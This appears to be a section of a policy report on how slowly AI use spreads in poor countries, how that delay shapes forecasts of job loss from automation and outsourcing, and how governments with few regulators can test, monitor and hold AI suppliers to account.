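| Rural areas of rich countries | By about 2025 | 2030–2035 | 1–6 | 2032–2040 | Trust, and uses that suit local jobs |
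| Cities in middle-income countries | By about 2025 | 2030–2035 | 1–6 | 2033–2042 | Local languages, and tools for informal businesses |
| Villages with a signal in middle-income Asia and Latin America | 2025–2028 | 2032–2039 | 3–10 | 2037–2050 | Speech in local languages, and credit to act on advice |
| Villages with a signal in sub-Saharan Africa | 2028–2033 | 2038–2048 | 9–19 | 2045–2060 | Smartphone prices, and free voice services for basic phones |
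| Places without reliable power or a signal | 2033–2045 | 2047–2065, or never | 18 or more | After 2055, or never | Public money for solar power, masts and satellite links |

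## How do these delays change forecasts of job loss?

If half of producers in African villages don't use AI routinely until the 2040s or 2050s, AI used locally can't take many jobs there before then. Forecasts of job loss often miss this delay because they stop at exposure, which measures only what AI could do. A job disappears only if the employer also uses AI, hands the work over to it and has nothing else for the worker to do. As a rough formula:

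jobs lost = exposed jobs × share of employers using AI × share of exposed work handed over − jobs that new demand creates

Anyone who treats an exposure figure as a forecast of job loss assumes that every employer uses AI for everything it can do and that no new work appears.

### Exposed jobs

The World Bank (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. AI could make another 16.2 percent of jobs in poorer countries much more productive, close to the 18.7 percent in richer countries. More than three jobs could therefore gain for every job at risk in poorer countries, compared with about 1.3 in richer countries.

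*Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint study by the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank, describes the index economists use to separate the two kinds of job. The index scores nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations on how well generative AI could do them, drawing on a survey of 1,640 workers, expert reviews and AI models. If nearly all of an occupation's tasks score high, as in much clerical work, AI could do most of the job. If the scores vary widely, as they do for many managers and shop assistants, AI could do some tasks while a person does the rest.

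Low-income countries have few clerks but many shop assistants and drivers. Less than 3 percent of their workers are in jobs at risk of automation.

Even that figure is probably too high, because the index assumes that people in the same occupation, such as bookkeepers, do the same tasks everywhere. Gmyrek and colleagues compared this assumption with skills surveys from 46 countries and found that people in poorer countries use computers less and do less analysis than people in the same occupation in richer ones. After they adjusted for this, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell well down the ranking of countries by exposure. The size of the correction is uncertain, since the surveys in developing countries mostly date from 2012 to 2016 and covered only urban areas.

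Within poor countries, most jobs exposed to generative AI belong to better-off people in cities. In Senegal, 30 percent of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6 percent in the poorest fifth. Farming has almost no exposure anywhere, so a typical village has few jobs that generative AI could directly replace.

### From exposure to lost jobs

Employers use AI for much less than it could do. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024. Only 12 percent used generative AI in their jobs, and the share ranged from under 3 percent in some countries to about a quarter in others. Workers in exposed occupations were more likely to use it, especially if they had degrees or lived in countries where more people used computers at work and got training. Henseke found no sign that AI had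 changed which tasks people did.

Those interviews are now old, and employers have probably handed more work to AI since then. In the United States, the share of workers using generative AI on the job rose from 26 percent in late 2024 to 43 percent in early 2026.

The example below applies the formula to two countries with 10 million workers each.

| Step | Rich country | Low-income country | Rich relative to low-income |
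|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in jobs at risk of automation | 14.2%, or 1,420,000 | 3%, or 300,000 | 4.7 times |
| Of these, workers whose employer uses AI agents or automation | 24%, or 341,000 | 2%, or 6,000 | 12 times |
| Of their work, the share handed over | 30%, or 102,000 jobs | 15%, or 900 jobs | 2 times |
| Jobs lost if new demand replaces a third of these | 68,000 | 600 | – |

The 24 percent is the share of American firms in the World Bank's survey that use AI agents or automation. Nobody has a comparable figure for low-income countries, so the 2 percent is a guess. It would be 0.7 percent if firms there trailed American firms by as much as internet users there trail in using ChatGPT, and 5 percent if they used AI half as much as firms in the six developing countries that the Bank surveyed. The last two rows are assumptions. The handover is lower in the poor country because firms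 in developing countries use AI in simpler ways.

With these inputs, the rich country loses 0.7 percent of its jobs, more than a hundred times the low-income country's 0.006 percent. Low adoption contributes most to that difference. If 5 percent of employers in the low-income country used AI agents, adoption and exposure would contribute about equally.

The exposed jobs in a poor country are mostly in banks, ministries and large firms, the employers most likely to adopt AI. If 10 percent of those employers used AI agents, the low-income country would lose 3,000 jobs instead of 600. That is still only 0.03 percent of its workforce.

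The adoption gap should narrow over time, but the exposure gap may not. Suppose that 80 percent of employers in both countries eventually use AI agents and give them 80 percent of the exposed work. The rich country would then lose 9.1 percent of its jobs before counting new demand, and the low-income country 1.9 percent. The delay is therefore the main reason poor countries lose fewer jobs now, while the kind of work people do would limit their losses later.

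New demand could also outweigh the losses. In the Bank's survey, firms in both the United States and the six developing countries expected AI to increase their staff by 6 or 7 percent over three years. But some of that growth would come at the expense of rivals, and owners tend to be optimistic about their own firms.

### What job adverts show

Economists look for job loss from AI in online job adverts because employers can stop advertising long before they dismiss anyone. The World Bank describes a study by Huang and colleagues that covered 84 economies, half of them high-income, between 2021 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, adverts for jobs that AI can replace fell sharply in the high-income economies. In the others, the fall was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

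The effect in the United States seems to have grown with time. In *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, Liu, Wang and Yu used 285 million US job adverts to compare occupations that AI can easily replace with similar ones that it can't. Adverts for the most replaceable occupations fell by 6 percent in the first year after ChatGPT's release and by 18 percent by the third year. If displacement took three years to reach that size in a country with plenty of computers and AI users, a small effect in poorer countries by 2025 is unsurprising and may not stay small.

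Some of the fall in adverts may not be due to AI. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that adverts for junior staff in exposed occupations fell more than those for senior staff, but that the gap opened in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They link the gap to how suitable the jobs were for remote work. Firms that hired heavily online during the pandemic may have stopped doing so.

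Employment records are better evidence for the United States because they count people actually hired. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment among 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Because this group is small, even a drop this large can leave total employment almost unchanged.

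Online job adverts miss most work in poor countries. About 80 percent of workers in low-income countries are self-employed, so adverts could at best describe the other 20 percent. Many of those work for small firms that hire through relatives, and farm households that need help at harvest ask their neighbours.

A self-employed person can also lose work without losing a job. Suppose a man in a market town earns his living by filling in forms and writing letters for people who can't. If his customers start using a chatbot instead, he will have less work, but no employer will have dismissed him or withdrawn a job advert. Researchers could detect his loss only by asking people like him about their earnings and hours, year after year.

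Averages for developing countries also hide places where AI use is already high. The World Bank reports that job adverts in China between 2018 and 2024 showed clear displacement, mostly in entry-level and well-paid jobs in larger, richer cities.

### When foreign clients automate

Workers in poor countries can lose their jobs to AI that nobody in their country uses. Commonwealth Bank of Australia ended an arrangement with offshore contractors after introducing AI and cut hundreds of jobs, according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. The bank's accounts showed no formal layoffs because it did not employ the workers directly.

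For these workers, the formula has to use the clients' adoption rate instead of the local one. Suppose 10,000 of the low-income country's 10 million workers do office work for clients in rich countries. If 24 percent of the clients use AI agents and give them 30 percent of the work, 720 jobs are lost. That is almost as many as the 900 lost in the rest of the economy before accounting for new demand. In the Philippines, where outsourcing provides roughly 4 percent of all jobs, the same rates would remove about 29,000 jobs for every 10 million workers.

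In South Asia, monthly job listings fell by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations that AI could most easily replace, the World Bank reports. In a broader analysis of about 196,000 firms, those highly exposed to AI cut their adverts by only 1.6 percent more than less exposed firms. The two figures are compatible because most firms advertise many kinds of job. Hiring slowed more at local branches of multinationals and at suppliers to foreign customers than at firms that sold only locally, which is consistent with foreign decisions causing much of the fall.

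Freelancers have lost more. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a study by Betai and Chen of one of the largest online freelance marketplaces, where most clients are in rich countries and most workers in developing ones. After ChatGPT's release, outsourced service positions fell by an average of 39 percent and the value of contracts by 48 percent. A few workers moved to more complex tasks. A client can end a freelance contract in a day, so these workers probably felt the effect of AI well before call-centre staff on longer contracts.

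### Are call centres shrinking?

Call centres employ far more people than online marketplaces do, and the evidence about call centres conflicts. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight straight quarters, after rising in every earlier quarter back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow along with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or shrunk while the rest has kept growing.

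Call-centre workers who leave rarely find a better job. Among those in middle-income countries who moved to another job, only 10.8 percent went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The Philippines, one of the industry's largest centres, reports growth instead. Its contact-centre association counted 1.68 million workers in 2025, up 4 percent, or about 60,000, from the year before (Ayeng 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*).

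The difference may come partly from what each source counts. The Philippine figure includes back-office work such as healthcare administration, and an industry association has reason to present its members' prospects favourably. Revelio, a workforce-data company, estimates employment largely from people's public online profiles, which may distort its estimates for countries where few call-centre workers have such profiles. Both sources may also be right, if clients are closing call centres in rich countries and moving some of the remaining work to Manila.

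The wider Philippine outsourcing industry has cut its 2028 jobs target from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million at best, the economist JC Punongbayan notes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The original target would have required growth of about 9.6 percent a year, but actual growth in 2025 was 3.7 percent. Punongbayan thinks the industry cut the target partly because it was too ambitious, and warns that job totals can't show how many people the industry would have hired without AI. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that revenue is still rising while job growth slows. This is what one would expect if each worker were handling more work.

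Whether employment grows depends on how many more calls clients buy when calls get cheaper. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues found that an AI assistant let customer-support workers resolve 15 percent more issues an hour. If the price of handling a call falls in proportion, and each 1 percent cut in price brings in about 1 percent more calls, employment stays the same. If each cut brings in only 0.5 percent more calls, a call centre needs about 7 percent fewer workers, and if it brings in 1.5 percent more, the centre needs about 7 percent more workers.

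AI translation and accent software could create new demand by letting a worker in Cebu serve customers in Japan or Germany. Fortune (2026) cites earlier research that found automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 percent. The studies on AI and offshoring that the World Bank reviewed variously report gains, losses or no measurable effect for developing countries.

All of this applies to AI that helps a worker on a call. An AI agent that handles the whole call replaces the worker rather than making them more productive. The chief executive of TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut customer-support costs by 25 to 50 percent. Wages are the main cost of a call centre, so most of that saving would have to come from employing fewer people or paying them less.

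US politics could also reduce call-centre employment overseas. A bill before Congress would require companies to notify the government before moving call-centre work abroad, and would bar companies that move it from federal grants and contracts. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, but clients may delay expanding abroad in case it passes. The effect on employment figures would look much the same as that of automation.

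### Money sent home to villages

City office workers often support relatives in the countryside, so automating outsourcing jobs can lower incomes even in a village with no AI and hardly any internet. Good estimates of how much outsourced pay reaches villages are hard to find, but an invented example shows how uneven the effect could be. Suppose a village has 200 households that each earn $150 a month, and ten of them also receive $60 a month from a son or daughter in a city office job. That money adds 2 percent to the village's income. If three of the ten workers lose their jobs to automation, the village loses 0.6 percent of its income, but each of the three families loses 29 percent.

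Those families might take a child out of school or sell a goat. The village shop would lose a little trade. A forecaster who looked only at AI use in the village would predict no effect until perhaps the 2040s.

### Who is connected

The workers most at risk from AI are more likely to be online than those who could benefit from it. Gmyrek and colleagues combined their AI exposure scores for jobs with data on internet access in 49 countries. In low-income countries, 13.2 percent of workers with a college education have jobs at risk of automation, and 72 percent of those workers are online. Across the sample, 441.8 million jobs could become more productive with AI, but 66.9 million of the people doing them have no internet access.

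The shortfall is largest in the poorest countries. Shop assistants make up a similar share of workers in Poland and Guinea-Bissau, and AI could help them with stock and sales in both. Nearly all of Poland's shop assistants are online, but only 4.3 percent of Guinea-Bissau's are. In Mali, 12 percent of workers have exposed jobs of either kind and only a tenth of those workers are online, so about 1.2 percent of the workforce could use AI in their jobs.

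Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poor countries may feel the disruption from AI sooner than the benefits. Their data support the claim that the benefits will come late better than the claim that the disruption will come early. A shop assistant without internet can't use a chatbot, though she might ask someone who can. But a clerk's risk of losing her job depends on whether her employer or its foreign client uses AI, and the surveys mostly measured whether people had internet at home or used devices outside work. Clerks with internet at home are more likely to work in offices that could automate, but some of those offices still keep their records on paper.

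The 66.9 million figure is probably too low, because the sample leaves out China and many low-income countries and covers only 43 percent of the world's employment.

### Office jobs that never appear

The formula counts existing jobs, but the larger loss in poor countries may be jobs that employers never create. Between 2012 and 2023, the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of employment in low- and middle-income countries. In Kenya, communications, finance and professional services accounted for 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. Clerical work also helped many women in today's rich countries into paid employment. Gmyrek and colleagues worry that poorer countries could miss that stage altogether, an outcome they call a "white-collar bypass".

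Young people and women would lose most. In upper-middle-income countries, 10.4 percent of workers aged 16 to 35 have jobs at risk of automation, compared with 4.3 percent of those aged 56 to 65. The share is about 10 percent for women and 6 percent for men. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have all tried to become centres for exporting services, and youth unemployment exceeds 25 to 30 percent in some countries in their region.

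Job loss is hard to measure when it takes the form of fewer openings for new graduates. If the number of graduates from a village secondary school who find office work in the capital each year fell from five to two, the change would appear in statistics, if at all, as three more people farming or selling phone credit, not as unemployment among clerks.

### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of use

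In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts rest mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

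A forecast of what AI can do changes the exposure term in the formula, and perhaps the share of work that employers hand over, but it doesn't directly change how many employers use AI. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño judged 48.7 percent of work in high-income countries and 22.5 percent in low-income ones suitable for agents. If AI could soon do all of that work, and every employer that now uses agents handed all of it over while the rest handed over none, the high-income country would lose 11.7 percent of its jobs and the low-income country 0.45 percent. Even a perfect AI would displace few people in the low-income country while 98 percent of employers there weren't using it.

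These delays make the gap between the two kinds of forecast much longer in some places than others. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, then based on the estimates in the previous section, half of producers in rich cities would be using AI routinely 3 to 9 years later, compared with 18 to 33 years later in sub-Saharan African villages with a signal.

Very capable AI might shorten those delays. It could write software for clinics and shops at almost no cost or learn small languages from far less data, and foreign companies could use it to sell bookkeeping directly to traders in Lagos. But people would still need phones, power and the money to act on its advice, and delays in getting these come largely from construction and low incomes. The estimates in the previous section also assume AI will spread as earlier technologies did, which may not hold for an unprecedented technology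 that is better than any expert.

Outsourced work is the exception because its clients are mostly large companies in rich countries, which are among the first to adopt new AI. Forecasts that capable AI will arrive soon therefore imply rapid job losses for call-centre staff in Manila and programmers in Bengaluru, even if they imply very little change for nearby farmers. If 60 percent of clients used AI agents and gave them 90 percent of the work, 5,400 of the low-income country's 10,000 outsourced workers would lose their jobs.

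### If AI spreads to manual work

Most people in poor countries work with their hands, so their exposure could rise sharply if AI could do physical work. World Bank economists modelled this by ranking occupations by exposure and assuming that a fixed share of the unexposed ones becomes exposed each year. At 2.5 percent a year, 25 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries would be exposed by 2035. At 10 percent a year, which the economists associate with breakthroughs in physical AI, three-quarters of occupations and more than half of those countries' jobs would be exposed, including many in farming and manufacturing.

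The Bank considers the slower scenario more likely. Neither growth rate comes from evidence about robots, and the ranking comes from scores for generative AI. An occupation with a lot of paperwork isn't necessarily easy to automate with robots. The 2035 result is best read as a measure of how many jobs would be affected if machines could do most routine physical work.

Even with exposure on that scale, far fewer than half of workers would lose their jobs. If 5 percent of producers in the low-income country used such AI by 2035 and handed 15 percent of the work to it, about 37,500 of 10 million jobs would be lost, or 0.4 percent. That is more than 40 times the 900 in the earlier example.

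Low wages would slow the spread of robots. Suppose a farm robot costs $20,000 and lasts five years. If a farm uses it 100 days a year, it costs $40 per day of use, before power and repairs. An American farm that pays a worker more than $100 a day would save money from the first season. Where a labourer earns $2 a day, the robot would have to replace 20 people to break even. Earlier farm machines followed this pattern. Comin and Mestieri found that poorer countries use them far less than rich ones do.

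Sharing equipment could change that calculation. A contractor with one spraying drone could serve dozens of smallholders in a week, as tractor owners already do in many villages, and each farmer would pay only for the hour she used. Landless labourers who spray and weed for daily wages would lose the most. They are among the poorest people in most villages and have no harvest of their own to fall back on.

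Machines elsewhere can also cause manual work to move or disappear, as already happens with office work. The World Bank notes that Ethiopia and Viet Nam specialise in exports from jobs with little exposure to AI today. If robots in richer countries could sew shirts cheaply, a factory in Hawassa, Ethiopia, could lose its orders even if it never bought a robot. If robots made large foreign farms much more productive, the price of imported maize would fall. That would help the many rural families who buy more food than they grow, but cut the income of those who live by selling food.

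## Who can check AI systems in places with few regulators and specialists?

Some farmers, clinics and ministries in poor countries already use AI tools, decades before most producers there are likely to, and some of those tools will give bad advice. Oversight capacity is the ability of a society's institutions to notice, correct and stop harm from AI systems. It involves five jobs:

- testing a tool before people rely on it
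- watching how it performs in use
- recording the harm it does
- correcting it or switching it off
- holding its supplier to account

By mid-2026, more than 80 countries had a national AI strategy, and Rwanda was the only low-income country among them. But a country can publish a strategy without being able to do any of the five jobs.

### Testing before use

A tool that works in one country can fail in another. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* gives two examples. A group affiliated with the University of Oxford trained a model on British hospital records to triage patients with suspected COVID-19, but the model did much worse on data from two hospitals in Viet Nam. In Thai clinics, a Google tool that screens for a diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20 percent of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting differed from that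 in its training images.

The Nigerian AI system that recommended far too many laboratory tests shows how hard such problems are to fix. The World Bank says it had learned medical norms better suited to Los Angeles than to Lagos. A doctor in a rich country can order a test to rule out an unlikely condition, and an insurer usually pays. In a small Nigerian clinic, the patient may have to pay, and there may be no laboratory.

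The finding seems to come from a 2024 study by McPeak and colleagues. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) cite that study in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* and describe how they then wrote and piloted new instructions for a language model, aiming for short answers that did not rely on excessive testing. They tried the model between January and May 2025 at two private clinics in the city of Kano, over 660 patient visits.

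Each patient first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma, who wrote a plan covering diagnosis, tests and drugs. The AI model commented on the plan and the health worker revised it. A doctor then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment. Research staff also offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. Afterwards the doctor rated the health worker's two plans without knowing which one the AI had influenced.

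The new instructions solved only part of the problem. With the AI's advice, health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but they added tests for urinary infection and anaemia that did come back negative. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

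The health workers liked the tool, and three academic doctors who later read a sample of the notes preferred the plans written with AI, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Reading notes afterwards is the cheapest way to check a medical tool, and here it would have led a ministry to approve one that did not measurably improve diagnosis or treatment. The better check took eight doctors, a laboratory and grant money, so most rural clinics could not repeat it. According to the trial's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, only a small proportion of Nigerian primary care patients see a doctor at all.

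Researchers rarely test health AI in clinics in poor countries. The World Bank describes a review by Sautmann and Weinert, who screened more than 280,000 papers in March 2026 and found 9,762 on health interventions that use AI. Only 57 of these tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in a low-resource setting, and 17 of the 57 measured the tool's effect on patients' health or on the quality, quantity or cost of care. Those 17 are the widely quoted 0.2 percent of articles. The review also excluded hospital specialties and most research in rich countries, so the figure doesn't mean that the other 99.8 percent of health AI studies ignore patients. But a health minister in Malawi who wants evidence from clinics like her own has 17 studies to choose from, spread over many tools and diseases.

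Governments have little capacity to check AI systems. In a World Bank survey, 80 percent of the 24 low- and lower-middle-income countries that answered had either no way to evaluate their AI systems or only basic methods, such as counting how often people used them. The countries that didn't answer are probably no better prepared.

### Watching a tool in use

An AI tool that passes its first test can still get worse if the supplier updates the model, a new crop disease appears, or people start asking different questions. A clinic or ministry can notice this by tracking simple numbers, such as the share of patients a tool flags for tuberculosis, and investigating any jump.

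Even careful teams can miss problems for weeks. In the Kano trial, an error in the clinics' record system meant that doctors always saw the plan without AI first, when the order should have been random. The researchers corrected this by late February, almost four weeks after the trial began, and had to exclude 169 visits from the doctors' ratings. They had research staff in the clinics every day, and a district health office would probably have taken longer to correct the error.

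A chatbot is in one way easier to supervise than a human adviser, whose conversations with farmers usually go unrecorded, because a chat service can store every answer for officials in the capital to read. But a model that runs offline on a phone leaves no central record unless its developer builds one, and where clinics keep paper notes, a reviewer has no digital records to compare the answers with.

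Electronic records allowed physicians to check AI Consult, an AI tool tested in Kenyan clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu and colleagues, reports that trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, after 16 clinics had used the tool. Like the academics in Kano, these physicians read notes, so they could check the tool's output against the record but not against the patient.

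### How much can one reviewer read?

Suppose a farm advice service gives 20,000 answers a month and employs one officer to check them. If she works 160 hours a month and each answer takes two minutes to check, she can check 4,800 of them, or 24 percent.

Two minutes per answer is optimistic. If the officer has to listen to a voice message in a local language, look up a pesticide and read the reply, she may need six minutes, and she would cover 8 percent. Kisan e-Mitra, a popular Indian government chatbot, has handled roughly 435,000 questions a month. Even at two minutes each, one officer could check 1.1 percent of those, and checking all of them would take about 90 people. In Kenya, every farm adviser who became a full-time reviewer would also leave about 5,000 farmers without an adviser.

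She can estimate how often the service gives harmful answers by reading a random sample. If 2 percent of answers are harmful, a sample of 400 will usually give an estimate between about 0.6 and 3.4 percent, and reading it takes only 13 hours. But sampling does little for the farmers who receive harmful answers, because she would see only about eight of the 400 harmful answers sent that month.

Triage finds more harmful answers by using a filter, such as a list of risky words or a second AI model, to pick out the ones most likely to be harmful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* describes how the tool in the Kenyan clinics applies this principle by grading possible errors green, yellow or red and interrupting the clinician only when necessary.

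Suppose the filter flags 80 percent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. The officer then has 320 + 1,960 = 2,280 answers to read, which takes 76 hours. The table assumes that she recognises every harmful answer she reads.

| What she reads | Answers read | Hours | Harmful answers found, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small random sample | 400 | 13 | 8 |
| A random sample, full time | 4,800 | 160 | 96 |
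| Only what the filter flags | 2,280 | 76 | 320 |
| What the filter flags, plus a random sample of the rest | 4,800 | 160 | 331 |

The 84 extra hours in the last row find only 11 more harmful answers, but those 11 are her only evidence of what the filter misses. If she read only flagged answers and the filter stopped working in one language, the service would appear to have become safer.

Small groups are easy to overlook in the same way. If 3 percent of the questions are in a minority language, a random sample of 400 contains about 12 of them, too few to show whether the service works for farmers who use that language. She would have to sample those questions separately, and either speak the language or find someone who does.

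Rare but serious errors are even harder to catch. An error that occurs once in 5,000 answers, such as a pesticide dose ten times too high, would happen four times a month. Even if she read a random 24 percent of answers, she would miss all four in about one month in three (0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33). She also reads answers after farmers have received them, so she may find an error too late to help the farmer who got it, though she can still warn others.

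The officer can't tell from the answers that a farmer described the wrong pest, that a speech program misheard her, or that she gave up because nobody understood her dialect. In Kano, too, the model worked only from what the health worker had written down. When the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctor had noted, its advice improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

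### Recording harm and stopping it

Someone has to trace harm to the AI system that caused it. The World Bank describes a 67-year-old widow whose government stopped her subsidised grain because an AI system had confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. The government had introduced the system to make decisions more accountable than when they were left to officials' discretion. Journalists and civil society groups found thousands of similar mistakes.

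That harm was relatively easy to trace, because the victims knew they had lost something and there was a list of who had been cut off. A farmer who loses her maize after bad advice can't easily tell whether to blame the advice, the seed or the weather. She may have no one to tell, and a district office that received her complaint would need to record which app she used. Many offices don't even record their own staff's use of AI. In a survey of 560 judges and other court workers in 96 countries, 44 percent had used AI for their work and only 9 percent had received guidance on it.

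Regulators in several developing countries have shown that they can stop a product. In 2023, Senegal's data protection commission rejected a company's plan to monitor its employees with facial recognition, and Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises to create a digital identity. In January 2026, the Philippines blocked Grok, the American company xAI's chatbot, over sexual images of people who had not consented to them. It lifted the ban five days later, once xAI had added safeguards.

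None of these three countries is in the low-income group, and all three cases involved a named company and a visible product. Acting against an anonymous farming bot that runs on a freely downloadable model would be much harder, and no single office can recall copies that people have already shared on memory cards.

Money is a large part of the problem. In a World Bank survey of data protection authorities, 43 percent of regulators in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. The survey measures opinion, and agencies everywhere tend to want more money, but that is unlikely to explain why the share is nearly three times as high in low-income countries. Expertise is scarce even in rich countries. The Alan Turing Institute found that British regulators in health, finance, competition and communications all lacked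 AI-specific knowledge.

### Holding a supplier to account

Most AI tools in poor countries come from private or foreign suppliers, so a ministry's main power over them is its contract. The ministry can demand to know what data the developers used, insist on a test with local patients before it pays, and keep the right to end the contract. Without such terms, a supplier can refuse to let anyone inspect its system. Some trade agreements also restrict governments' right to demand source code, though the African free trade area's digital protocol allows regulators to inspect algorithms in the public interest.

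Fines work only if the company pays them and keeps operating in the country. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million penalty against Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, for breaking consumer and privacy laws. Meta responded that it might leave Nigeria. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, and a country the size of Malawi or Togo would have far less bargaining power. Many farm and health services also run inside WhatsApp, so a ministry that confronted Meta would put them at risk. Rich countries have trouble collecting fines as well. Italy fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million, and the company has neither paid nor deleted the data.

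### Does a late start buy time?

One hopeful argument is that if most African villages won't use AI heavily until the late 2030s or the 2040s, their governments can let richer countries make the serious mistakes, see which rules work, and copy those. The World Bank similarly suggests that developing countries act as "fast followers".

In 2021, the World Health Organization endorsed software that reads chest X-rays to screen for tuberculosis, and by 2025 several commercial products had passed its independent tests. A small health ministry can choose one of these products without running its own trial, although it should still check the software on local patients.

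Governments have less to copy so far on general AI rules. The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive law, but the EU has delayed most of its obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into other products. By the estimates given earlier, AI use in African villages with a signal will reach one adult in ten between 2028 and 2033, and half of adults between 2038 and 2048. Their governments would therefore have zero to five years of European enforcement to learn from when use reaches one in ten, and 10 to 20 years when it reaches half. This makes the argument for copying rules from elsewhere much stronger for the AI that may eventually run farms and clinics than for the first chatbots.

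Copying a law is easier than enforcing it. Of 121 economies in a World Bank database, almost all have a data protection law. But when the Bank assessed 53 economies, countries at every income level fell short of the minimum needed to implement and enforce such rules. Poor countries have had years to study Europe's privacy law, and many have adopted something like it. Their main shortage is of trained inspectors, which waiting longer won't fix.

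The first reply to the argument is that harm can arrive before useful tools do. A farmer needs a smartphone, a data plan and a model that handles her language to use a chatbot, but a criminal needs only her phone number to call her with an AI imitation of her son's voice. In rural Nigeria, where about three times as many adults own a mobile phone as use mobile internet, fraudulent calls can reach far more people than chatbots can. Where mobile money is common, as in Kenya, the victim's savings may be accessible through the same phone.

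The World Bank also expects harm to spread faster than benefits, and notes that faked recordings and mass phishing travel quickly in countries with weak cybersecurity. There are no good counts of how much fraud in African villages involves AI. But these harms can reach places where few people use AI, so slow adoption gives governments no extra time to prepare.

Dependence on foreign suppliers also forms early. It often begins with a free pilot or a donor's package, which bypass normal purchasing rules. As the system accumulates records, settings and links to other software, it becomes harder to replace. By the time officials sign a formal contract, they have in effect already chosen the supplier. A ministry that waits until 2035 to write its rules may be unable to enforce them without shutting down its own clinics' software.

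This reply is weaker for individuals, who can switch chatbots in a minute, and for services built on models that anyone can download. A government can also address the problem it raises cheaply, without AI experts, by putting a clause in every pilot agreement that gives it the records in a usable format and the right to leave.

The third reply concerns safeguards. Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and to be careful with medical questions, mostly in English and other large languages. Safety tests published in 2025 and 2026 have generally found these protections less reliable in languages with little online text, though the gap varies a good deal between models. Adapting a model for local use can weaken them further, because training on new data can undo built-in protections even when the developer only wants to improve the model's Hausa. Copying rules from elsewhere doesn't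 fix this. If a regulator in Kigali adopts a European testing requirement word for word, a European laboratory's results will still cover hardly any of what Rwandans type or say.

Late starters therefore have a limited advantage because they can borrow test methods, contract terms and lists of approved products. They still have to build complaint lines, local-language tests and agencies that can act, and people already need protection against fraud.

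### What could fill the gap

Governments can start checking AI systems under existing law, without an AI act. The Senegalese, Kenyan and Philippine regulators all acted under general laws on data or cybercrime. Consumer, medicine and pesticide laws could cover much of what those laws miss, since a dangerous dose does the same harm when a chatbot recommends it. The United Kingdom took an inexpensive first step in 2023 by asking its regulators how far their existing powers covered AI.

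But these laws are often badly enforced already. They also tend to require a complainant and a culprit, and they punish harm after it has happened. Data protection law governs how a company uses a farmer's information, not whether its advice is correct.

Standards bodies have published or are drafting more than 800 voluntary standards on AI, including guides to assessing a system's impact and managing its risks. A ministry with two computer specialists can require a supplier to follow one, so that the supplier does most of the paperwork. Another cheap tool is a model card, a short document that describes what data the developers used to build a model and which groups of people it works for.

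Critics object that companies can produce the documents that standards require without changing the product. Large firms also dominate the committees that decide what "safe" or "fair" means, and developing countries make up only a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards. A standard is most useful when a buyer can refuse to pay a supplier that ignores it, but a village clinic using a free app has no payment to withhold.

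Countries could pool their few specialists in a shared regional regulator that tests tools, keeps a common record of incidents and negotiates with suppliers. In a hypothetical case where a full test of a medical tool costs $200,000 and a local check costs $20,000, ten countries would spend $2 million on separate full tests, but $400,000 if they shared one full test and each did its own local check. Joint buying has worked for vaccines through Gavi, an alliance that combines the orders of poorer countries. Estonia, Finland and Iceland jointly own the system their agencies use to exchange data.

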